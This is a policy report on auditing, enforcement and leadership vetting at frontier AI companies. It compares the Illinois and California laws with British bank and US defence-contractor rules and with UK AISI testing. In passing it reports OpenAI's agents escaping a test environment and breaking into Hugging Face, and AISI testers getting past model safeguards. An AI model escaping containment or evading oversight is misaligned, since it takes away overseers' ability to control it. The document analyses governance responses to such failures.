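Auditors can look systematically for problems that whistleblowers would report only if they happened to see them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that auditors should do more than test models, because harm can also come from a model that a company never releases. They want auditors to interview staff and to have access to the models' internals, the training process, the allocation of computing power and the records of how the company makes decisions.

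To examine the Hugging Face break-in, an auditor would have needed the test environment's logs, its alerts and the name of whoever was supposed to read the alerts. Minutes of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would have shown whether its members knew about such tests. Published model descriptions include none of this information.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. At the lowest, which they consider the most that current practice achieves, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which they recommend that leading developers adopt soon, auditors see more confidential material and assess the whole company. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so no audit available today could reliably expose managers determined to mislead the auditors.

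Brundage and colleagues would leave the audits to private firms and charities, because governments lack enough experts and move slowly. A public-interest body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from such a market. Their argument still has a good precedent in accounting. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. After Enron's fraud came to light, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect auditors of listed companies. The paper takes that board as its model.

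Illinois requires audits but has no supervisory body. Under the state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything it has published, but may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking copies or notes.

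The auditor's report must assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior staff to run them and given them real authority. This gives an outsider a legal reason to examine how a frontier AI company is managed. But the auditor's basic task is to check compliance with the law, which mostly means compliance with the company's own framework. If the framework commits the company only to "monitor internal tests as appropriate", an auditor could find that somebody did some monitoring and pass the company, even if nobody was monitoring at night. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the audits as a move from documenting risk management to demonstrating that it works. That is right only if the framework's commitments are specific enough for an auditor to find that the company has broken them.

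The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. It chooses what to redact, on limited grounds such as trade secrets and public safety, and can redact the state's copy too. The attorney general may therefore have to sue to see the most important passages.

California has begun to set up supervision of AI auditors. Under SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate expert "independent verification organizations" and set the grounds for suspending them. Under section 8898.4 of the text published as GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers do not have to hire one.

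An early version of the bill gave developers a strong incentive to have their models certified. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a designated body had certified a model, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. The victim of an accident would have had to overcome that presumption. This protection might have persuaded many companies to take part, but they would have looked for the least demanding certifier. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the case.

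AB 1405, signed with SB 813, will bar unregistered auditors from auditing compliance with state law starting in 2029. Legislators softened its independence rules before passing it. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version forbids them to seek or accept such a job only during the audit, so they can apply as soon as it ends. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for moves in either direction between auditors and the companies they audit.

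The larger danger is that auditing becomes a yearly formality. Brundage and colleagues warn against a "checkbox exercise" and note that a finding can go out of date within days if the model or the software around it changes. They want each finding to lapse when its assumptions stop being true, and a new review after a major release or serious incident. Illinois's annual audit would have missed most of what happened at OpenAI between May and July 2026 unless it had taken place during those weeks. An audit at another time could still have found that nobody was responsible for reading the alerts.

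### Enforcement so far

Only California and the EU could enforce their laws in 2026, and no penalty under California's law, SB 53, is publicly known. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with high hacking ability. OpenAI, which wrote the framework and could revise it, replied that the wording had been ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods.

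When Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November, he relied on laws much older than SB 53. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, which seems similar to what he alleged, but it excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. He would also have had to connect the statements to a risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Finally, SB 53 provides only for penalties, but Bonta wanted a judge to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models.

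The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent out requests for information that month. A request does not mean that the Commission suspects a breach, but a company can be fined just for giving false or incomplete answers. The Commission can go on to test a model itself, require the provider to reduce a risk, or restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Before imposing a fine, it must share its preliminary findings with the company and let the company respond.

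European enforcement is the more serious prospect because the fines are larger. For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, the maximum fine is $1.2 billion, 400 times the highest penalty for a single violation in New York or Illinois. All these penalties fall only on the company, whereas managers in some other industries can be personally liable.

### Washington's attempt to override the states

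AI companies and the Trump administration have complained that developers cannot follow fifty different sets of state rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened some states with the loss of broadband funding.

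A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. Congress can override a state law, or a court can strike it down, but by October 2026 Congress had not overridden state laws on frontier AI. The order also did little to deter states from legislating. Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week later, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315*, so the state's Republicans supported it too.

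The Justice Department could argue in court that one state is regulating commerce in the others. That argument became harder in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers elsewhere raise pigs for pork sold in the state. A free-speech argument has better prospects. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderated content, because that part compelled them to speak on controversial subjects. Developers could object that SB 53 makes them publish opinions about catastrophe. California would answer that a framework describes the company's own safety procedures, which is closer to a product warning than to a political opinion.

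California, New York and Illinois have adopted nearly the same thresholds, definitions and list of subjects, which also weakens the complaint about fifty sets of rules. California may let a developer follow an equivalent federal rule on reporting incidents instead of the state's, and New York has a similar clause. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it also requires equivalent independent audits.

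SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, and lawful federal activity does not count as a catastrophic risk. If a Pentagon contract barred a company from disclosing an incident involving a military model, the company could argue that it did not have to report it to California.

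## How governments vet the leaders of banks and defence contractors

No law on frontier AI lets an official reject a company's choice of chief executive. Britain's financial regulators can reject a bank's choice. In the United States, a foreign company that buys a defence contractor may have to let the Pentagon approve many of the contractor's directors. The banks and contractors are still private businesses whose managers make nearly all the commercial decisions.

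### Which bankers need approval

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, checks that British banks and insurers are financially sound. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how financial firms behave. Since 2016 the two have run the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which Parliament created after the 2008 financial crisis. A parliamentary commission had found that senior bankers escaped blame by claiming ignorance or saying that decisions were made collectively.

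The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) explains that a bank needs approval before it appoints a chief executive, head of finance or head of operations. The bank also needs approval for the people who chair its board and the board's audit, risk and pay committees.

The bank must first check that a candidate is "fit and proper" by assessing their honesty, integrity, reputation, competence and financial soundness. The bank also collects references from their employers over the previous six years. The regulators then review the papers and interview about one candidate in twenty.

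Each senior manager also has a statement of responsibilities, which lists what they are accountable for. Some duties, such as looking after the firm's culture and its whistleblowing procedures, must appear in at least one manager's statement.

In the year to September 2020 the PRA received 1,360 applications and approved 1,146, while firms withdrew 98. It had never formally rejected anyone. Outsiders cannot tell from this how strict the PRA is, because the process may be a formality, or candidates whose interviews went badly may withdraw before the decision.

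Regulators also make mistakes. In 2010, under an earlier system, they approved Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with little experience of banking, as chair of the Co-operative Bank. Three years later the bank was £1.5 billion short of capital.

### When a senior manager is personally liable

Regulators can fine or ban a manager for personal misconduct, such as dishonesty. Under the "duty of responsibility", they can also act against a manager for the firm's failures, but only if they prove that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the area concerned, and that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. A senior manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail commits a crime that carries up to seven years in prison.

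The best-known case concerns Jes Staley, who became chief executive of Barclays in December 2015. In 2019 the FCA asked the bank about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender, and Staley approved a letter in reply. According to the letter, the two men were not close and had lost touch well before Staley joined Barclays. The FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025) describes hundreds of emails that contradicted this. In them Staley called Epstein one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends, and the two were in contact in the days before Barclays announced Staley's appointment.

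The FCA decided in 2023 to fine Staley £1.8 million and ban him from senior posts in finance. He took the case to the Upper Tribunal, which upheld the ban on 26 June 2025 but cut the fine to £1.1 million because Barclays had since withheld deferred shares he might have received. According to Fountain Court Chambers' *Landmark decision on integrity in financial services cases* (2025), Staley had broken the rules that require a senior manager to act with integrity, be open with regulators and disclose what they would reasonably expect to be told.

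The FCA punished Staley for misleading it, not for his friendships or how he ran Barclays. In 2023 no American agency had comparable power over Sam Altman. A regulator with Britain's integrity rule could have investigated whether he misled his directors, but an investigation would not have settled that November's crisis. Staley's case took almost six years from the letter to the final notice, and he had left Barclays in 2021.

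The duty of responsibility has been much less useful. No regulator had brought a case under it by May 2026, according to Mondaq's *The King’s Speech*. The regime as a whole also produced few cases at first. Sheen's *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years* reports freedom of information figures showing 34 FCA investigations and one successful enforcement action in the nearly five years after the regime began in 2016.

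### Whether it changed how bankers behave

The PRA argues that the regime works mainly through everyday supervision. When its staff find a problem at a bank, they ask which senior manager will fix it. In an internal survey, about 70% of supervisors thought the regime had helped them hold individuals to account.

For its evaluation, the PRA also interviewed practitioners, reviewed its own data and sent a voluntary survey to 140 firms, 120 of which replied. Of the senior managers who responded, 94% thought the regime had improved behaviour in the industry, as did 96% of the firms' governance departments. Among the managers, 83% said their own working practices and those of close colleagues had improved. Half of the firms thought the industry had become more risk-averse.

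Reid objects in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the PRA surveyed fewer than a tenth of the 1,500 institutions it regulates. A sample of that size can still be informative. The bigger problem is that the firms were answering their own regulator, which the PRA itself gives as a reason for caution. In a separate survey of bank employees, which is better evidence, the share who believed their leaders took responsibility when things went wrong rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. Nobody can say how much of this modest improvement the regime caused without similar figures from another industry.

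Ministers now want to halve the regime's administrative burden. On 22 October 2026 the two regulators proposed to abolish the regime's lower tier, under which firms certify less senior staff every year. That tier covered about 139,000 people in 2025, according to Mondaq's *FAQs On Proposed Reforms To The UK Senior Managers And Certification Regime*. Firms would save around £2 billion over ten years, according to the estimate in National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026). The changes need an act of Parliament and would take effect in the second half of 2027.

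The regulators would also stop approving some senior managers in advance. A firm would assess the candidate itself and notify the regulators of the appointment, though the manager would owe the same duties as before. A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026) lists the posts, which include the head of internal audit and the chairs of the risk and audit committees. These posts are an odd choice for lighter vetting, because their holders are supposed to challenge the chief executive, who may prefer someone agreeable.

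The head of operations would still need approval. DLA Piper's *Senior Managers And Certification Regime Reform* (2026) reports that both regulators cited the dangers of frontier AI and cyber incidents as reasons for this. British officials would therefore still vet the banker who protects a bank from frontier AI, although nobody vets the managers of the companies that build it.

### Defence contractors with foreign owners

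An American company needs a facility clearance before it can work on classified contracts. The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency investigates the company and its leaders. The most senior manager, usually the chief executive, must personally qualify for access to secrets. Anthropic received a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, so the US government has probably vetted at least one of its leaders.

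If a foreign company controls the contractor, the DCSA requires extra safeguards, because the owner could order the contractor to hand over secrets. The two strictest in common use are the proxy agreement and the special security agreement. BAE Systems, Britain's largest defence company, runs its American subsidiary under a special security agreement.

| | Proxy agreement | Special security agreement |
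|---|---|---|
| Who votes the owner's shares? | American citizens whom the DCSA has approved, normally at least three | The owner, but the DCSA must approve the outside directors |
| Does the owner have a seat on the board? | No | Yes, but the outside directors must outnumber its representatives |
| What can the owner decide? | Only the largest matters, such as a sale, a merger or bankruptcy | Ordinary business, through its directors |
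| What is the owner excluded from? | Almost all management | Classified and export-controlled work |
| Can the company see the most sensitive secrets? | Yes, like an American-owned company | Often only if officials find that this serves the national interest; some allied owners are exempt |

The approved directors must be American citizens who live in the United States, hold security clearances and have no earlier ties to the owner or the contractor. Under both agreements, they sit on a permanent board committee, the Government Security Committee, with any cleared executives of the company who are also directors. The committee, which the owner's representatives cannot join, oversees how the company protects secrets and reports to the DCSA every year. Visits by the parent company's staff generally need advance approval.

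The owner accepts all this because it wants the contracts. If it breaks the agreement, the DCSA can suspend the facility clearance, and the subsidiary then can't win new classified work.

### Appointing a head of safety

Suppose a frontier AI company wants to promote a researcher to head of safety, with authority over internal tests. Under a regime like the one for British banks, the company would collect references, decide that the researcher was fit and proper, and apply to a regulator. It would also draft a statement of responsibilities, which might include watching AI agents around the clock during tests and investigating any unexpected traffic.

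The regulator could check the candidate's honesty much as it checks a banker's. Competence would be harder to judge, because experts disagree about what a good head of safety should believe. Paul Christiano, for example, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent while warning that people might soon lose control of AI. One official might see such a view as a sign of expertise, while another might expect the candidate to obstruct the business.

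OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in 2026, and its engineers took two months to understand the suspicious traffic. If a statement of responsibilities at OpenAI had covered such traffic, the regulator would have known from the start whose job it was to investigate, and could have asked what that person did during those two months. This part of the British regime would work well for AI companies, even if the regulator could not block the person's appointment.

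However, a head of safety who is personally liable for every escape might run fewer dangerous tests, and the company would then know less about its models. The regulator would have to make clear that failing to test can also be unreasonable.

Under the defence model, officials would concentrate on the directors to whom the head of safety reports. At OpenAI, for example, the nonprofit's board can replace Zico Kolter, the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, without telling California's attorney general. If the government had to approve the committee's members, as it approves a contractor's outside directors, the company could not quietly fill the committee with people who always agreed with management. A rule like the one that excludes a contractor's owner could also keep the chief executive and large investors out of the committee's decisions to halt a release.

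### What AI lacks

Vetting works in these industries partly because a company needs the state's permission to operate. A bank cannot take deposits without authorisation, and a contractor cannot see classified information without a clearance, so neither can ignore a regulator who rejects a candidate. No general law in Britain or the United States requires a licence to train a frontier model. The US government could make approval of directors a condition of classified AI contracts, but that would not bind companies without such contracts.

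Regulators also have fairly settled standards for what a banker should have done. If a bank runs short of cash, they can compare its reserves with the required minimum. There is no equivalent minimum for monitoring AI agents, so "reasonable steps" would at first mean whatever the regulator and the courts decided afterwards. The industry could write such standards, and liability would give it a reason to do so, but early cases would be unpredictable.

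The PRA supervised about 7,850 approved senior posts in 2020, so its staff have seen many candidates and many ways managers fail. There are only a handful of frontier AI companies. Britain's AI Security Institute has people who understand the models, but they have no experience of assessing executives.

Regulators' limited experience with AI failures is a poor reason to wait. Banking regulators learned a great deal from the failures of 2008, while the serious break-ins by AI agents date from 2026. But Parliament tightened the rules on bankers only after taxpayers had rescued several banks.

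The most serious obstacle to vetting AI executives in the United States is political. In Britain, ministers do not decide individual applications to the PRA, but an American regulator might answer to officials such as Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. Such an official could reject a competent head of safety for defending limits that the Pentagon disliked. Any power to reject executives would need an independent regulator, published reasons and a quick appeal to a court.

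### Proposals to license or supervise AI companies

In May 2023, Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to withdraw the licence if a company broke safety standards. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body that would license developers of advanced models on condition that they maintained good internal practices for managing risk. Neither plan required officials to approve individual executives, although a licensing body could have added that condition.

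Critics replied that established companies would help write the conditions and that small rivals could not afford to meet them. The danger is real, but a high threshold for computing power or revenue would exempt most small developers. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous for America's lead.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows a different part of bank regulation, the rules that make a bank hold more capital when it takes more risk. To estimate how much damage a model could do, Mehta would multiply the computing power used to train it by two scores between 0 and 1. One score measures how autonomously the model acts, and the other measures how many users and systems it reaches, each relative to the industry's leader. A model with half the leader's autonomy and a tenth of the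 leader's reach would count for a twentieth of the computing power used to train it. Riskier models would need more testing, tighter isolation and more audits, and the most important companies would face stricter company-wide requirements.

The formula would give a powerful model in a sealed test environment a score close to zero, because the model reaches almost nobody. But OpenAI's agents were supposed to be in such an environment before they broke into Hugging Face. Mehta recognises the problem and would give every highly capable model a minimum score for reach. Setting that minimum would take judgement, and the resulting number would be much less solid than a bank's capital ratio.

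Rosenbacke and colleagues make the proposal closest to the senior managers regime. They want every consequential decision at an AI company to have a named owner and a record, made in advance, of who challenged it and what they said. A company could start this on its own. They would later add a supervisor inside each company who could stop a large training run, the release of a highly capable model or the use of agents outside a closed environment. Companies would pay for supervision through a common fund, so that none paid its own supervisor, and no company could dismiss its supervisor. They do not propose that officials approve executives in advance.

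A company may use the named person as a scapegoat for a failure with many causes. To guard against this, Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a review should judge how the person decided rather than the outcome. A manager who wrote down the uncertainties and answered the critics would then have a defence even after an accident. They admit that managers would still be tempted to choose whatever is easiest to defend. Three of them work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they have a stake in the idea.

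The supervisor's power would at first come from a contract, which a company could leave when stopping became expensive. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this and want legislation eventually. They point out that banks in New York supervised one another by agreement before the law took over. Their clearing house examined members when rumours spread and could expel those that failed.

Legal powers do not guarantee effective oversight either. Switzerland's regulator had broad authority over Credit Suisse and had worried about the bank for years, but it never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. A supervisor at an AI company would face at least as much pressure not to intervene, because the company could lose its lead over competitors if a training run were stopped, and the supervisor would depend on the company's staff to explain the danger.

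## Britain's science ministry and the companies it dealt with

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) understood frontier models well but could not give orders to the companies that built them. Switzerland's regulator, by contrast, had strong powers over Credit Suisse but hesitated to use them.

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in February 2023 to help make Britain a "science and technology superpower" by 2030. Labour kept the department after winning the 2024 election and moved the government's digital services into it. Andy Burnham abolished it in July 2026, soon after he became prime minister.

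### Four jobs in one department

DSIT sought investment from AI companies, above all in data centres. It made agreements with them about using their products in public services. It housed the AI Security Institute (AISI), which needed their consent to test their models. It also decided AI policy, including whether to regulate them. The department needed good relations with the companies for the first three jobs, but the fourth might require it to upset them.

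Ministers saw no contradiction between testing AI and pursuing growth. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, from February 2025, Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", promised one of the world's biggest clusters of AI innovation and changed "Safety" in AISI's name to "Security". He argued that testing would help growth because businesses would use AI only if they could trust it. That is often true, but it doesn't address cases where a safety rule would lose Britain an investment.

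In July 2025 Kyle signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI about using its models in areas such as justice, security and education. The memorandum is "voluntary, not legally binding" and contains no targets for judging success, according to Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government's OpenAI deal*. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called it "very thin on detail" and wanted assurance that public data would stay in Britain under British law. Martha Dark of Foxglove, which had criticised the competition authority's decision on Microsoft, thought OpenAI wanted the data to train its next models. DSIT replied that the partnership gave the company no access to government datasets.

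The memorandum was not binding, so it could not have transferred any data. Its effect on DSIT's independence is the better reason for concern. Under the memorandum, OpenAI might also invest in British data centres and share more technical information with AISI. The company could therefore become a supplier to the government, an investor in the country and a source of technical information for AISI, and a minister who imposed unwelcome duties on it would put all of that at risk.

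In November 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked how often ministers had met OpenAI to discuss platform safety. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for DSIT that ministers had held six meetings with the company between January and June, on "issues including" support for businesses, public services and AI policy. She did not mention safety, though her list was not complete and AISI's scientists had their own contacts with OpenAI. Her answer still suggests that ministers spent much of their time with the company on promotion and partnership.

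### How ministers drew the line

In April 2026 OpenAI paused Stargate UK, a data-centre project, and an MP asked what the science ministry (DSIT) would do to stop other companies from withdrawing investments. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, answered on 28 April, "Decisions on investment are a matter for private companies" (*AI Growth Zones*, 2026).

The government was legally right that a company's decision to stop investing was its own business, but ministers took some of the credit when companies chose to invest. Narayan told MPs in July that one of his first acts in the job had been to negotiate for 100,000 advanced chips to come to Britain. He also credited the government's support with attracting more than £28 billion of private money to its AI growth zones, where it speeds up planning permission for data centres.

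On the day of the Stargate answer, Narayan also answered an MP who had asked about requiring independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI systems with dangerous offensive abilities. In *Artificial Intelligence: Safety* (2026), he replied that the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use". He had taken the same position in a September 2025 answer, saying that Britain's existing expert regulators were best placed to do this. Under this approach, for example, a medicines regulator deals with AI in medical devices.

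That approach works for a hospital's diagnostic tool, but the MP had asked about development. When a company tests a hacking agent on its own computers, no patient, borrower or customer is using it, so it is unclear which existing regulator would be responsible. In a December 2025 answer about autonomous systems that evade human control, Narayan accepted that models might behave in ways nobody intended.

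He was readier to rely on law on questions about chatbots and their users. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an answer from February, he pointed to companies' existing duties under the Online Safety Act and said the government would fill any gaps in it. Ministers were thus willing to regulate how products affected the public, but left investment and most of the development to the companies. They had shown even less concern with company leadership in 2023, when the two ministers who gave evidence soon after Sam Altman's dismissal did not mention it.

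### What AISI can do

AISI's scientists test models before release, under voluntary agreements with the developers. They look for abilities that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon, and for signs that a model could escape human control. They share their findings with the developer and British security agencies, and publish some of them. They cannot halt a release or compel a company to hand over a model.

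The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a budget about eight times the roughly $10 million a year that its American counterpart receives, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). According to AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the time its testers needed to find a general way around a model's safeguards had grown from minutes to several hours between model generations. The testers could still get past some safeguards in every system they tested. The report was "not intended to make policy recommendations", according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

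AISI and policymaking overlapped at senior levels. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that in 2025 AISI's founding director, Oliver Ilott, became DSIT's interim director general for AI, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, took on a second role as the prime minister's AI adviser. These appointments brought expertise into policymaking, but they also put people who had depended on the companies' cooperation close to the decision on whether to regulate those companies.

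MPs questioned Narayan about AISI's lack of legal power on 8 July 2026, in a session published as the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether relying on American companies' goodwill was satisfactory. Narayan answered that the result mattered more than the legal mechanism. As far as he knew, no country outside the United States had used a law to obtain models before release. He said Britain was the only other country whose government could test unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it had gained this access by building a team the companies wanted to work with. He did not rule out a law but thought ministers should first ask whether it would endanger that access.

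Maynard replied that the access was already inadequate. AISI had been unable to verify how well the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked, and it had produced only interim results on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it had so little time. Narayan disputed this and offered to send the committee more detail. When Maynard suggested that Britain could not stop a release, Narayan agreed: "We cannot stop those models". He added that Britain could not stop capable Chinese models from spreading either, so it had to become more resilient instead of trying to contain every danger.

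The minister's argument depended on the access continuing, and he called it "very tenuous". In September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, saying only certain American organisations had it. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and still had early access to some of the most capable models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

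By 12 October AISI was testing the latest generation again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* describes this as a reversal of the White House's ban after lobbying by Narayan. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. Narayan was more open about the future. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes Narayan as saying that a country that relies on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

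A British law might not have prevented any of this. If the British government had ordered Anthropic to hand over a model that the US government wanted kept in the United States, the company would probably have obeyed the US government or delayed selling the model in Britain. But a legal duty would have given the company a reason to refuse the White House's request, which a voluntary agreement did not.

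OpenAI and Anthropic have told the committee how they would respond to a British warning. According to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, a Polish report of the hearing, OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon said the company would investigate at once and could stop training a model or not release it. Lord Booth-Smith, Sunak's former chief of staff, who now represents Anthropic, said the company would withdraw a model if AISI or the intelligence services showed convincing evidence of danger. Each company would decide for itself whether the evidence was convincing. Both men warned that their companies could not always switch off a model running on another firm's computers.

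### Whether investment screening could reach an AI company

Britain's strongest power over who owns technology companies comes from the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets a minister block, unwind or attach conditions to an acquisition that threatens national security. DSIT never held this power. While DSIT existed, the unit that administers the Act belonged to the Cabinet Office.

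The Act applies when someone gains control of a company, either by crossing 25%, 50% or 75% of the shares or votes or by gaining material influence over its policy. The competition authority found that Microsoft had long had material influence over OpenAI. AI is one of 17 sensitive sectors in which an investor must have approval before going above 25%, and a deal completed without it is void. However, the original definition of the AI sector covers only AI for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics or for cybersecurity. Ministers can call in other deals for review, usually up to five years after completion. They can also review the purchase of a foreign company if it operates in Britain or sells to customers there.

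If Alphabet sold Google DeepMind, which is based in London, ministers could certainly examine the sale. Intervening in OpenAI's 2025 restructuring would have been harder to justify. The restructuring gave Microsoft about 27% of the new public benefit corporation, apparently a large enough stake to qualify for review, and OpenAI has a London office and many British customers. But a minister would have had to argue that the stake endangered British security, even though the government already runs much of its work on Microsoft's software. The government publishes its final orders but not every review, so officials may have reviewed the deal without the public knowing.

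The Act would not have applied to Altman's dismissal, because no shares or votes changed hands. When a deal does fall under the Act, ministers can have some influence over how the company is governed. In January 2024 they allowed the Emirati telecoms group e&, which owned about 15% of Vodafone, to form a closer partnership with the company. The conditions included a national security committee to oversee Vodafone's sensitive work. The Pentagon requires a similar committee at defence contractors with foreign owners. Ministers could ask for one at an AI company, but only if an investor first did something that triggered the Act.

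### Matt Clifford's two jobs

Matt Clifford was one of the most influential people in British AI policy. He helped set up the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the task force that became AISI, wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and advised the prime minister on AI until 2025. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. DSIT sponsored ARIA until July 2026, when the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) took over.

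On 2 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Clifford would be its managing director of international affairs, dealing with governments outside North America. He intended to stay on as ARIA's chair. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* points out that ARIA pays for a licence to use Anthropic's technology, so he would have chaired one of his employer's customers. According to Figueiredo (2026), in *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*, Anthropic said that ARIA's executives, not its chair, made purchasing and programme decisions, and that Clifford would recuse himself from anything involving Anthropic.

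Onwurah wrote to Narayan two days later. In her letter, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what assessment officials had made before approving it. Clifford decided on 6 September to resign, saying he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. The next day Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, which oversees BIST, sent six questions to the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, in *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026). He asked whether the government would publish its assessments and review the rules on moving from senior policy roles to technology companies. He also complained that the department had not told his committee about the resignation.

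The science minister, Chris McDonald, replied to Onwurah for the government on 18 September. McDonald (2026) explained that officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and that BIST's interim permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant, had agreed safeguards in August. Clifford was to stay out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and was not to use what he learned at ARIA to help the company. He would remain chair until 6 November while BIST looked for a successor. Until then, ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards.

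McDonald described the August assessment but did not publish it. He said he had confidence in the safeguards and had asked officials to consider strengthening BIST's procedures. The rules for Clifford's last two months look stricter than the August rules McDonald described, which were meant for an open-ended appointment. This suggests that officials at first treated the conflict too lightly.

Nobody has produced evidence that Clifford did anything improper. Recusal can work when a conflict concerns a few contracts, but much of ARIA's research involves AI. Clifford's job at Anthropic was also to influence governments, including the one that had appointed him. Darling (2026), in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*, complains that British start-ups would now have to compete with a well-connected lobbyist who was supposed to champion them.

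Sunak has also advised Anthropic since leaving office. The committee that vets former ministers' jobs saw a "reasonable concern" that his appointment could appear to offer unfair access and influence, according to the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*. Sunak confirmed that he would not advise the company on specific British policies.

This was one of the few disputes in which Parliament quickly changed who held a post. MPs succeeded because ARIA's chair is a public appointment, but they had no comparable influence over anyone's job at Anthropic.

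### Where the department's work went

The UK government announced DSIT's abolition on 22 July 2026 in *Machinery of Government changes*. It argued that technology and innovation are the foundation of all industry, culture and public services rather than separate sectors of the economy, so they belonged in the departments where they could do most for growth. The table shows the moves that matter most for AI companies.

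| Work | Until July 2026 | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy | DSIT | Cabinet Office, with a new AI Taskforce close to the prime minister |
| AISI | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
| Use of AI in the public sector | DSIT | Cabinet Office, though the Government Digital Service went to the culture department |
| Science, innovation and ARIA | DSIT | BIST |
| Online safety and telecoms | DSIT | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |
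| Investment screening | Cabinet Office | BIST |

Narayan now attends cabinet as minister of state for AI and works across the Cabinet Office and BIST, according to Claire Penketh of BCS, the professional body for computing. Bill Mitchell, also of BCS, welcomed having a minister for AI in the cabinet and said it was overdue, but warned that the changes could disrupt AI governance.

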